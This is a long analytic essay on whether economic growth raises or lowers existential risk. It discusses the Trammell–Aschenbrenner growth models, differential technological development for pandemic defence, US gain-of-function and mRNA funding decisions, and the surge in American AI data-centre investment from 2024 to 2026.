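If the world has to pass through a peak in the hazard, the peak's height is no reason to go slowly, at least when the hazard depends only on technology and policy. A higher peak does make survival less likely, and a reader in a discussion titled *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested that hurrying might be a mistake if the peak is high enough. A high peak could be a reason to stop before reaching it. Stopping might give humanity a very long time if most of today's hazard comes from new research, but not if it comes from existing weapons.

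### Risk from the act of development

The model so far covers only state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add transition risk, such as the risk from a new experiment in a virology laboratory, by letting the hazard rate depend on speed:

h = h̄ A^α Ȧ^ζ x^β.

The exponent ζ (zeta) determines how much more dangerous each year becomes when technology advances faster. Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ but halves the time spent on each stretch of technology, so if policy stays the same, the risk from that stretch is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1).

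| ζ | Hazard rate when speed doubles | Risk from the same stretch of technology |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | halves |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as high | 0.71 times as high |
| 1 | twice as high | unchanged |
| 2 | four times as high | twice as high |

The effect of faster growth therefore changes sign at ζ = 1. At this value, the risk from each experiment does not depend on how many others take place at once. The Stanford economist Charles Jones used such a case in *Life and Growth* (2016), which compares developing technology to Russian roulette. If the player spins the cylinder before every shot, six shots in a minute are as dangerous as six shots in a week, so the player can reduce the danger only by taking fewer shots.

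Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) makes the same assumption about AI, according to Trammell and Aschenbrenner. In both models, the chance of survival depends on how far technology advances, but not directly on how fast. If γ is above 1, it is best to stop at some level, because further consumption is worth less and less while each new technology still puts everybody's life at risk. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* summarises Jones's conclusion that even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction, but that people might accept more risk if AI could also help them live longer.

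Experiments might be more dangerous when run at the same time than one after another, which would put ζ above 1. For example, inspectors might be unable to visit every laboratory, or people might not have time to learn from one accident before the next. If one inspection could cover several experiments, ζ might be below 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not estimate ζ.

Holness-Tofts and Snodin, in *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, doubted that speed itself is the problem. They imagined spending on AI rising tenfold, with 80% of the extra money going towards checking that new systems work correctly. They did not think this would increase risk, even though development would be very fast. Their example suggests that people who fear speed may really fear that dangerous work will outpace protective work.

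A planner who responds to the danger can also change the value of ζ at which acceleration switches from lowering risk to raising it. Once the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values for β and γ. Faster development makes each year more dangerous, so the planner spends more on safety, and the model assumes that the same spending protects against everything under way. That assumption is reasonable for wastewater monitoring, which can detect an outbreak from any of several laboratories, but less so for safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

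Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates this benefit. The threshold also stays at 1 until the planner starts making sacrifices, which is about 25 years away in the simulation. They do not claim that faster growth generally reduces transition risk.

The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner) puts more emphasis than the earlier version on finding the safest growth rate. Its December 2025 abstract criticises a literature that treats stagnation as perfectly safe, and concludes that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth increases both consumption and safety.

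The new version also gives a reason why growth can be too fast. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider the case where the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. In that case, faster growth reduces state risk but increases transition risk. The safest growth rate may be finite, but it is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

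The safest growth rate depends heavily on the balance between state risk and transition risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that state risk is 0.05% a year and transition risk rises with the square of the growth rate. If transition risk is also 0.05% a year when growth is 2%, then 2% is the safest rate. If transition risk at 2% growth is a quarter as large, the safest rate is 4%, and if it is four times as large, the safest rate is 1%. Slowing down makes the world safer when growth is above the safest rate, so 2PM goes too far in concluding that slowing down does not reduce long-term risk.

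### Separating technology from income

Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not compare growth in different countries, so using their model to study where growth happens requires extending it. In their version, danger and income both come from the level of technology, A, and one planner sets policy for everyone. A billion dollars therefore has the same effect in the model whether it is in Malawi or the United States.

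They do mention geography when choosing how much the planner would pay to save a life. They start from an American estimate but adjust it down because the planner represents all countries advanced enough to deploy existentially dangerous technology. Malawi is probably not one of these countries, so its income would not affect the planner's willingness to pay.

In the extension, F is frontier technology and Y is potential consumption in the countries that develop it. One planner still makes policy for these countries. Their consumption is Yx, where x is the share of potential consumption they keep, and the hazard rate is h̄F^α x^β. With the simulation's values for α, β and γ, the hazard rate is proportional to F until the planner starts giving up consumption, because x is 1. After that, if the value of the future is held constant, the planner's choice of x makes the hazard rate proportional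 to F^0.2 × Y^(−0.4).

| What grows by 1% | Hazard rate before the planner buys safety | Hazard rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier technology and frontier income | +1% | −0.2% |
| Frontier technology only | +1% | +0.2% |
| Frontier income only | no change | −0.4% |
| Income in a country that does neither kind of work | no change | no change |

"Neither kind of work" means neither developing frontier technology nor paying for protection against it. The table shows only the immediate change in the hazard rate. Advancing technology also means reaching later and perhaps safer levels sooner, which can lower cumulative risk even when the hazard rate immediately rises.

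The rows show that the effect of growth in a frontier country depends on whether it raises income, technology or both. American incomes might rise because cities allow more housing, without much new work on AI or biology. This comes close to growth in frontier income only, which in the extended model can reduce risk but not increase it. A secret military programme that develops dangerous technology but adds nothing to ordinary incomes would have the opposite effect. The AI industry increases both technology and income, so its effect depends on whether governments already respond to wealth by demanding more safety.

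In the extended model, growth in Malawi has no effect because the model leaves out the ways it could have one. It doesn't include wars, state failure, laboratories outside the frontier countries, or the small amount of research that Malawian growth would support directly or through imports. The result reflects only that a country's willingness to pay for safety has little effect outside its jurisdiction.

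Catch-up growth matters once a country can deploy dangerous technology itself, because its government's willingness to pay for safety then affects everyone. If the country is poorer than the other frontier countries, its people value extra consumption more, and its government would rationally accept more danger from its own companies and laboratories. Growth might therefore add to the danger when a country reaches the frontier, then reduce it as the country becomes rich and this difference shrinks.

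### Protection that does not keep pace

Acceleration helps in these models because protection advances with technology or improves as people grow richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which it does neither. Let

h = A x, A = (1 + t)^k and x = (1 + t)^(−2).

Here nobody chooses x in response to danger or wealth. It falls at a fixed pace, as it might if safety depended on treaties that take decades to negotiate. A larger k means that dangerous technology advances faster. For k below 1,

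H = ∫₀^∞ (1 + t)^(k−2) dt = 1 / (1 − k).

If k is 0.5, H is 2 and the chance of survival is about 13.5%. If k is 0.8, H is 5 and the chance falls to about 0.7%. Once k reaches 1, H is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Stagnation, where k is 0, is the safest of these cases, with an H of 1 and a survival chance of about 37%. Stopping technology is no longer fatal, because protection continues to improve without it.

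Yudkowsky's argument that growth speeds up unfriendly AI more than friendly AI has a similar structure. If he was right, growth in a frontier country would increase k more than x, while growth in a poor country like Malawi would barely affect either. Growth would then be safer in Malawi than in the frontier country.

Holness-Tofts and Snodin questioned whether growth favours dangerous AI work. They observed that money for AI safety seemed to come from richer people than money for AI capabilities, which came indirectly from ordinary purchases and advertising. If people buy more safety as they get richer, growth should increase its share of spending. Their observation predates the current AI boom, and much AI funding now comes from investors who expect a profit. Richer donors may also do little to help safety work that needs time more than money.

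Protection probably depends partly on technology and partly on time. Better sensors and vaccines come from research, so they should arrive sooner if all technology advances faster. Training inspectors or building trust between rival governments may take nearly as long in a fast-growing world as in a slow-growing one. The model's conclusion is therefore more convincing for dangers that people can counter with equipment than for dangers that require new institutions. Speeding up only the protective technologies would avoid much of the problem, but the model assumes that all technologies speed up together.

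### Whether the danger is temporary

Faster growth has a long-term benefit only if there is a "time of perils", a dangerous period that eventually ends. Trammell and Aschenbrenner credit the philosopher David Thorstad with pointing out that people have mostly asserted this idea without defending it strongly.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer Thorstad with a model in which risk rises and then falls as people grow richer. Risk falls once people are rich enough to value further safety more than further consumption, so no one has to predict a particular invention that will make the world safe. Thorstad criticised an earlier draft of the model, but they believe that the 2024 version is robust to his criticism.

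The answer still depends on β being larger than α, which would let people reduce the danger without becoming poorer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner defend this assumption partly by arguing that if it were false, humanity could survive only if consumption fell to zero. That would itself be a catastrophe, so the speed of growth would make no difference. This is a reason to focus on the case in which the assumption holds, but it is not evidence that the assumption is true.

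Aschenbrenner's earlier model, from 2020, includes a less hopeful possibility. It divides the economy into a consumption sector and a safety sector, and people can work in either as researchers or producers. The hazard rate rises with a fixed power of consumption output and falls with a fixed power of safety output. If the power on consumption is much larger than the power on safety, growth increases the danger faster than people can reduce it, and catastrophe may be unavoidable.

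Snodin and Holness-Tofts directed their strongest criticism at the fixed powers in *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, an assessment to which Trammell contributed. Safety technology might be weak today but become much more effective later, for instance if mature AI systems help prevent disasters. People might also switch to less dangerous consumer goods. In either case, estimates based on past technology would be a poor guide. Snodin and Holness-Tofts expected the real course of risk to depend on which technologies arrive first, how dangerous those technologies are and how stable important institutions remain.

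This objection applies only partly to the 2024 model. Its result about spending less time at each level of technology holds for any continuous relationship between technology and the hazard rate, as long as cumulative risk is finite and technology alone determines the hazard rate. But the prediction that risk will eventually fall still depends on a particular formula.

Snodin and Holness-Tofts concluded that the earlier paper should change people's views on its main claims "a bit, but not much". They were more confident in two limited conclusions, that the best amount to spend on protecting their future rises as people get richer, and that a time of perils can follow from fairly simple economic assumptions, without a long list of guesses about future inventions.

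They also defended a wager in favour of growth. Suppose growth is more or less inevitable, and it either always increases risk or always reduces it, but nobody knows which. If it always increases risk, humanity is doomed however fast the economy grows. Almost all the value at stake therefore lies in the possibility that growth reduces risk, so people might as well speed it up. Snodin and Holness-Tofts warned that the effect of growth may change direction over time, in which case the wager fails.

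Gabriel welcomes delay because it gives people alive now extra years of safety. The wager also leaves this out, because it compares only very long futures.

### When governments do too little

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments' response to existential risk is far from optimal, even if they discount the future at a conventional rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite this argument and accept that inadequate policy could weaken or reverse their result. But they think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting enough to outweigh a richer world's greater demand for safety.

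Spending too little does not by itself reverse the result. Suppose the planner values the future at only a tenth of its true worth but otherwise responds to wealth in the same way. With the simulation's values for β and γ, and the true value of the future held constant, the hazard rate would eventually be about six times as high at each level of technology. But the world would still reduce its cumulative risk by moving through each level faster. The effect could reverse if policy does not respond to growth at all, or if policy improves only with time, as in the counterexample.

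Rivalry between countries could cause such a failure. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 discussion of the forerunner, Shulman argued that how much people consume is not the main reason for dangerous military spending. A country may develop a risky technology because it fears that a rival will conquer it, and may keep doing so however rich its people become. Unlike a single planner, a real government bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe, and it may lose a war if it stops developing the technology before its rivals do.

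This objection matters most for growth in frontier countries, because they can turn extra income into a faster arms race. The American government might spend higher revenue on inspecting more laboratories if it feels secure, but on more dangerous research if it believes that China is about to overtake the United States.

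## Speeding protective technology ahead of dangerous technology

In Karnofsky's example, a synthetic pathogen becomes possible after 20 years and its remedy after 40. Speeding up only the remedy can shorten the dangerous period between them more than speeding up everything. If the remedy arrives after 25 years, the dangerous period lasts five years, and if it arrives after 18, there is no dangerous period. Speeding up all sectors equally cannot eliminate the dangerous period, because it never changes the order in which technologies arrive.

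Differential technological development is an attempt to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002). He recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this meant doing more research on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and delaying biological weapons as much as possible. Bostrom also wanted more disease monitoring, stockpiles and quarantine rehearsals, because measures that contain an ordinary epidemic would also help against an engineered pandemic.

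Bostrom had less faith in bans. In a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, he thought it would be extremely difficult to prevent every breach of a ban. That may not matter much for chemicals that destroy ozone, since each breach does only a little damage. But a single breach could be fatal if the banned product copies itself. Bostrom's example was a self-replicating nanobot, and a contagious virus also copies itself.

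The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thought this was too dismissive. He noted that the locks on his house would not stop a determined burglar but still benefit him. He also suggested that public opposition had made some kinds of nuclear technology so expensive to develop that hardly anybody explored them, although no law banned them outright.

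### Whether whatever can be invented will be

A common objection to slowing a field of research is that somebody else will do the work anyway. Bostrom discussed it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which the online introduction *Differential technological development* quotes at length. He called the underlying claim the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

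Bostrom replied that policy can matter even if this is true, because the effects of a technology depend on when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. A tool for designing viruses would do less harm in a world that already had fast vaccines and clean indoor air. In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines, for example, had to come after long-range sea voyages, and if they had come first, they could have prevented the pandemics that devastated the Americas.

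Bostrom also noticed that people rarely use the objection against funding increases. For example, scientists do not ask governments to save their money because foreign laboratories will do the work. He suggested that this might be self-interest, but he also gave a more respectable explanation. Suppose an invention slightly benefits the country that develops it but does more harm to the world as a whole. If the harm will happen anyway, even an altruist might want their own country to have the benefit. But if every country reasons this way, none of them delays the invention, and the world loses time it could have used to prepare.

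### Kinds of protection against a pandemic

Sandbrink, Hobbs, Jacob Swett, Allan Dafoe and Sandberg (2022) worked out in *Differential technology development* how governments and other funders might apply the principle. They distinguished three kinds of technology that can reduce the risk from a dangerous one. The examples below apply their scheme to pandemics.

| Kind of protection | How it reduces risk | Example |
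|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | changes the dangerous technology itself | a weakness deliberately built into a laboratory virus |
| Defensive technology | limits the harm without changing the dangerous technology | vaccines, outbreak detection, air disinfection |
| Substitute technology | provides similar benefits with less risk | vaccines for wild animals that do not use a self-spreading virus |

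Defensive technologies work best together. The Centre for Future Generations' *Reinforcing biosecurity* proposes detecting new pathogens by metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, so nobody has to know what to look for. Scientists would then develop a vaccine within 100 days of detection, while respirators and air disinfection slowed the spread.

A simple calculation shows why slowing the spread matters. If infections double every five days, they double 20 times in 100 days and grow about a million-fold. If air disinfection and respirators lengthen the doubling time to ten days, infections grow about a thousand-fold. The same vaccine then arrives when the outbreak is a thousandth of the size. (These doubling times are invented, and real epidemics slow down as people become immune or change their behaviour.)

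Far-UVC, ultraviolet light with a wavelength of about 200 to 235 nanometres, can disinfect air. Conventional germicidal light has a longer wavelength and can damage eyes and skin, so it is less suitable for direct use on people. Far-UVC looks safer, but uncertainties remain. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, describes a call by the charity Blueprint Biosecurity for experiments to find out whether far-UVC irritates the eyes, at what dose and for how long. The results would help donors decide which uses to fund and regulators decide what exposure to allow.

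To use the principle, a funder must be able to predict roughly what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Sandberg's example is gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. A funder worried about work on one family of viruses could pay for better containment and a vaccine against the whole family. Funders can also speed up a technology by buying it early. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number sold. If far-UVC lamps followed the same pattern, which is not certain, ten doublings would cut their price by almost 90%.

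Sandbrink's thesis, *Panoptic dual-use management* (2023), suggests a less burdensome method for choosing between ordinary research projects. Funders would score each virology proposal for dual-use risk and use the score to break ties between projects near the funding cutoff. If two proposals look equally valuable but only one would teach people how to make a virus evade immunity, funders would choose the other. They lose little scientific value, and researchers have a reason to propose safer work next time. Sandbrink designed this for small risks spread across many projects. Individual review is still better for the few highly dangerous ones.

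### Who pays for protection

Companies already produce some protective technology without help. Nielsen gives the example of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet aircraft, which never fully recovered from a series of early crashes. Other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft because passengers could see the danger and their own lives were at risk. Nielsen calls this connection between danger and demand a "safety loop".

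The incentives for pandemic defence are much weaker. An employer who disinfects office air protects the staff, but also their families and everyone else they would have infected, who pay the employer nothing. A laboratory that accidentally started a pandemic would go bankrupt long before it compensated the victims. Markets therefore tend to produce too little protection and too much risk, even when everyone wants to avoid a pandemic.

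Nielsen wants liberal societies to change their values and institutions so that they strongly favour protective technology while remaining liberal. One option is to tax activities that endanger other people, and perhaps put revenue from the tax into a fund that invests in protective companies. He offers this as a starting point for further work, and he does not know how strongly a society should favour protection over other goals.

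Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, added distrust of central power to the principle. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), he proposed "d/acc", which usually stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves and that spread power, instead of leaving a small elite to decide what is safe for everybody. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he compared this kind of defence to democratic Switzerland and contrasted it with the lords and castles of medieval feudalism. He counted open-source vaccines and growing interest in indoor air among the year's progress.

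An air purifier suits this approach well, since a school can use one without asking a central authority to identify the attacker. Besides defence, according to ChainCatcher's report on his post, Buterin supports legal liability for people who build or use AI, and the ability to impose a "soft pause" that would cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99%.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about combining light regulation with defensive technology. To succeed, this strategy would need effective defences against every kind of weapon of mass destruction, since a single gap could be enough for a catastrophe. The paper accepts that particular defences can still be worthwhile. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check what customers ask for, which could reduce some biological risks at small cost.

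### Telling protective research from dangerous research

Bostrom's original paper shows how hard it is to classify a technology as protective or dangerous. In 2002, he listed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, among the technologies especially worth promoting. He acknowledged its dangers but thought the world would have to face them eventually, and that a superintelligence could help with other risks. Nielsen suspects that few people today would call work on superintelligence protective, although he has come to think that using superintelligence for protection may be essential.

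People with strong incentives to predict how research will be used have also failed to do so. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that did not reflect radar. Soviet censors saw no military value in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers later used his book to design a stealth bomber.

Sandberg replies that dangers are much easier to predict reliably when they come from the feature that defines the technology, when progress is gradual, or when the technology spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. The danger of making a pandemic virus more transmissible is clear without a detailed forecast, but a general method for editing genes is much harder to judge, as are the distant effects of almost any discovery. Nielsen recommends that several independent groups assess a technology and repeat the assessment as circumstances change.

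Even if people correctly predict what a line of research will do, it may both protect and endanger people. In 2011, teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The researchers hoped to show health agencies which mutations to watch for in wild viruses, but the results might also have helped somebody make a pandemic virus. Vaccine research can have this problem too. Sandbrink's thesis includes viral engineering for vaccine design among its case studies of dual-use risk, and Nielsen points out that an attacker could vaccinate its own side before releasing a disease.

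The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in a 1955 essay that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs" (quoted in Matt Clancy's 2023 *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*). He observed that attempts to keep military science secret had worked for perhaps five years.

Clancy answers that half a decade could be very valuable if AI is about to transform society. The overlap between protective and dangerous technology also varies a great deal. A study of which mutations help a virus spread is useful to both attackers and defenders, whereas an attacker gains little from better air filters. *Beyond Defensive Technology* asks whether engineers could build technologies that work only when used for defence. Funders can act on the clearest cases, several of which are in pandemic defence, without classifying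 every technology.

### Slowing research in one country

A country that restricts dangerous biology may lose the work to foreign competitors without making anyone safer. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, warns that the United States will give up its lead in biotechnology if its government "rides the brakes." On this view, falling behind is itself a security risk, because a rival might have the technology in a war.

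When a government stops funding research, other funders can keep it going, as happened with stem-cell research in the United States. In 1996, Congress banned federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Private funders kept the field going, and some states paid for research partly to stop it from moving abroad.

Sandberg concludes from his survey of past bans that they work best when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. Biology mostly fails the first condition because much of the work can be done in an ordinary laboratory. But few laboratories want to make pandemic viruses, and those that do usually depend on public grants and journals. Restrictions can therefore slow legitimate research much more than they slow secret weapons work.

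Even a temporary delay can be useful. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) describes a model in which a technology starts in either a harmful or a harmless state. People can find a way to fix a harmful one, at a rate that depends on time and on the scale of use. The rate does not rise with scale, and may fall, because harm from a widely used technology is harder to correct. As an illustration, if the rate were 20% a year at a small scale and 5% at a large one, the chance of a fix within five years would be about 63% at the small scale and 22% at the large one.

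International rules would reduce the incentive to move research. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argues that biotechnology needs both global and national rules, though it finds current international bodies outdated and short of money. In the interview *Kevin Esvelt and Jonas Sandbrink on risks from biological research* (Moorhouse and Righetti, 2022), the two scientists discuss a pandemic test-ban treaty to restrict particularly risky experiments. The treaty would be narrower than a general ban on gain-of-function research, but governments would still have to agree on which experiments are too dangerous and detect violations.

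Protective research has an advantage here, because one willing funder is enough. Sandberg connects this to the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose 20 laboratories each consider the same harmful experiment, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

Suppose 20 funders consider a valuable protective project, and each has a 20% chance of recognising its value. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one funds it is about 99%. More countries with research budgets therefore mean more chances for both mistakes and good decisions. But funders are unlikely to decide independently when they read the same journals and follow the same fashions.

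Restrictions can also serve interests unrelated to safety. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for the ban. A biosecurity rule could similarly burden new laboratories more than established companies, which can hire enough lawyers to comply. Bostrom's 2002 list of protective technologies includes surveillance, which governments can also use to control political opponents.

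Buterin favours defences that many people can own and use. Convergence Analysis, a research group, suggests that speeding up protection will usually meet less resistance than taking money or knowledge away from researchers. Neither approach fully solves the problem, because subsidies can also enrich established firms, and a patent holder or government can withhold a vaccine. Some important protections, including DNA screening, work badly unless almost every supplier takes part.

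### Whether general progress would be safer

A government that cannot reliably identify protective research might do better to support all science and expect a richer world to handle the dangers. In his report, Clancy estimates that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to somebody who earns $50,000 a year. He weighs this against the dangers of a period in which more people can engineer deadly viruses. Science would still be worth speeding up if these dangers killed up to about 0.15% of people each year, roughly 12 million at the present population, provided they could not end civilisation.

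Forecasts of the danger differ widely. Clancy uses a tournament in which 170 people, about half subject experts and half generalists with good forecasting records ("superforecasters"), debated long-term risks. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the median expert gave 10.25%. The groups differed even more on extinction, where the annual risk Clancy calculates from the experts' answers is 140 times the risk from the superforecasters' answers.

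These differences can reverse the conclusion. In one version of Clancy's model, if the experts are right, faster science does more harm than good when the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. If the superforecasters are right, the future would have to be worth far more than that. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

Paul Christiano, who defended growth against Yudkowsky, made a different argument for selective progress. He argued that if someone had replaced the world of 1800 with that of 1900, people would have enjoyed the next century more, but the same later events would have happened a hundred years sooner. Since progress must eventually reach physical limits, he thought that speeding it up would do much less for the distant future than changing its direction. His argument leaves out the risk the world faces while it waits for further progress, which is the reason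 for speed in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

Supporting progress in general is still a reasonable fallback for research that nobody can classify as protective or dangerous. But when a technology is clearly protective, speeding it up brings protection sooner without bringing the danger forward. Even if all science is worth supporting, a universal vaccine may deserve funding before a study that makes flu more transmissible.

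### What governments have done

The COVID-19 vaccines are a strong example of governments speeding up a protective technology. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine 326 days later. Earlier vaccines had usually taken many years. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, began with about $10 billion and grew to roughly $18 billion by autumn 2020. It paid companies to build factories and make doses before trials had shown which vaccines worked. Pfizer took no development money from the programme but had a $1.95 billion advance order from the American government.

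Eighteen billion dollars is about 0.6% of what the world spends on research in a year, so a rich government can greatly speed up a particular technology without changing its economy's growth rate. But the vaccine effort in 2020 also needed years of earlier research on related coronaviruses and on mRNA, the molecule in the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines that instructs cells to make the viral protein. A future emergency programme would depend on similar work done before anyone knew which pathogen it would face.

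The US government paused funding for certain gain-of-function experiments on flu, SARS and MERS viruses in October 2014, then lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review process. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14292 required agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous" gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. It also ended funding for this research in countries of concern, such as China, and in other countries without adequate oversight.

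The order defines dangerous research partly by its possible results, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or helping it resist a vaccine. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. This penalty gives universities a strong incentive to comply, but it gives privately funded laboratories a much weaker one. The order therefore also called for a strategy to deal with research that receives no federal money.

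In August 2025, the US health department announced it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that these vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and that the money should go to other kinds of vaccine. Many vaccine researchers disagreed. They particularly valued mRNA because manufacturers can quickly adapt it to a new virus.

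By Bostrom's standard, the May order helped because it slowed research that could make pathogens more dangerous. The August decision did harm by slowing one of the fastest known defences against them. The other vaccines Kennedy preferred might work well, but they would have to be ready in time. The American economy was much the same in both months, so economic growth does not explain the difference between the two decisions.

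### What this means for where growth happens

Differential technological development sorts growth by the technology it advances, and not by the country where it happens. The point fits into a simple formula. If output in a country rises by ΔY, the change in risk from the extra research is roughly

ΔY × r × (a d − b p).

Here r is the share of extra output that goes to research, d is the dangerous share of that research, and p is the protective share. The symbol a is the risk that a dollar of dangerous research adds, and b is the risk that a dollar of protective research removes. The terms in brackets determine whether growth raises or lowers risk, and r affects only the size of the change.

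If, for example, a dollar of dangerous work adds twice as much risk as a dollar of protective work removes, American growth makes the world safer when more than two dollars go to protection for each dollar of dangerous work, and more dangerous when less than that does. Nobody knows a and b well, but it is possible to change d and p. The August 2025 decision affected nearly $500 million of research, almost 16 times the $32 million in extra research that comes from a billion dollars of growth happening in the United States rather than in a country like Ethiopia.

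Growth may itself change the mix of protective and dangerous technology. Clancy cites evidence that health has taken a rising share of research in rich countries, and that the cost of complying with major American health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. Both trends are consistent with people paying more for safety as they get richer. But the evidence is only a correlation, and most health research, such as work on cancer drugs, has little to do with pandemics.

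Where a technology is developed also matters if it helps attackers and defenders equally. Bostrom called such advances neutral for security unless "countries we identify as responsible" make them, which increases those countries' lead over potential enemies. This argument would favour growth in those countries, but rival governments are unlikely to agree on which countries are responsible. The argument is also less convincing for a virus that could escape from any laboratory than for a weapon that stays under a government's control.

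Poorer countries can sometimes lead in protective technology. Scientists in South Africa and Botswana identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, and South Africa reported it to the World Health Organization on 24 November. South Africa's sequences gave vaccine makers everywhere an early warning. Its laboratories had built their skills partly through long experience with HIV and tuberculosis. South Africa is much richer than Malawi, but it was far from the frontier in AI and in most biotechnology.

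Within days of South Africa's warning, the United States barred most travellers from eight southern African countries, including Malawi. The region lost tourists and trade, even though its early warning had helped the whole world. Nielsen's safety loop can therefore fail between countries as well as between companies and customers. A poor country has more reason to invest in surveillance if richer countries help pay for it and compensate it for reporting an outbreak.

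Catch-up growth can also supply skills that vaccine manufacture depends on. The Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker by number of doses, produced the COVID-19 vaccine that Oxford University and AstraZeneca had developed. When infections surged at home in 2021, India stopped most exports for several months, and countries that were counting on its doses had to wait.

In May 2021, Malawi destroyed nearly 20,000 expired doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine, some from a shipment that had arrived less than three weeks before its expiry date. Faster delivery from abroad would have helped Malawi use them in time, and so would more clinics and health workers. Growth in Malawi could pay for the clinics and workers without adding much to either dangerous or protective research.

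## Growth led by AI investment in the United States, 2024 to 2026

American companies are spending more each year on data centres, the buildings full of chips where developers train and run AI models. By 2026 they were spending so much that economists were arguing over how much of the country's growth it explained. Growth in a rich country has rarely been so concentrated in one advanced technology.

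Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent company) spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). After the first-quarter results, their plans for 2026 totaled $725 billion, up from an earlier estimate of $670 billion, as 劉 reported in *拆解科技巨頭最新財報* (2026). In July, Amazon raised its plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, and Alphabet raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*. The four companies spent $207 billion in the third quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Their total for 2026 may reach $740 billion, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

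These companies can no longer pay for all of this investment from their earnings. In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after running costs and investment. A year later they were $45.2 billion short. The four companies and the software firm Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Bank of America expects capital spending by the largest data-centre companies to reach as much as $1,163 billion in 2027.

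General economic growth cannot explain an 80% rise in one year. Lenders and shareholders are paying for data centres because they expect AI to be very profitable, and they could stop while the rest of the economy kept growing. So it matters a great deal which part of the American economy an extra billion dollars comes from. The four companies' spending equals about 2.4% of American output. If that share of an extra billion went into their data centres, it would pay for about 17 minutes of their yearly spending. If the whole billion went there, it would pay for about 12 hours. (Both figures are slightly too high for American AI, because some of the money pays for warehouses or for data centres abroad.)

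### How much of American growth comes from AI

Estimates of AI's share of American growth in 2025 range from roughly zero to 92%, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026). The dispute is mainly about imports. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces, so when an American company buys a foreign chip, statisticians count the purchase as investment and then subtract it as an import. Computing equipment makes up roughly three quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, and much of it comes from Asia. If all the equipment is foreign, a $10 billion data centre adds only about $2.5 billion to American GDP. Economists at Goldman Sachs concluded that AI investment made "basically zero" difference to growth in 2025.

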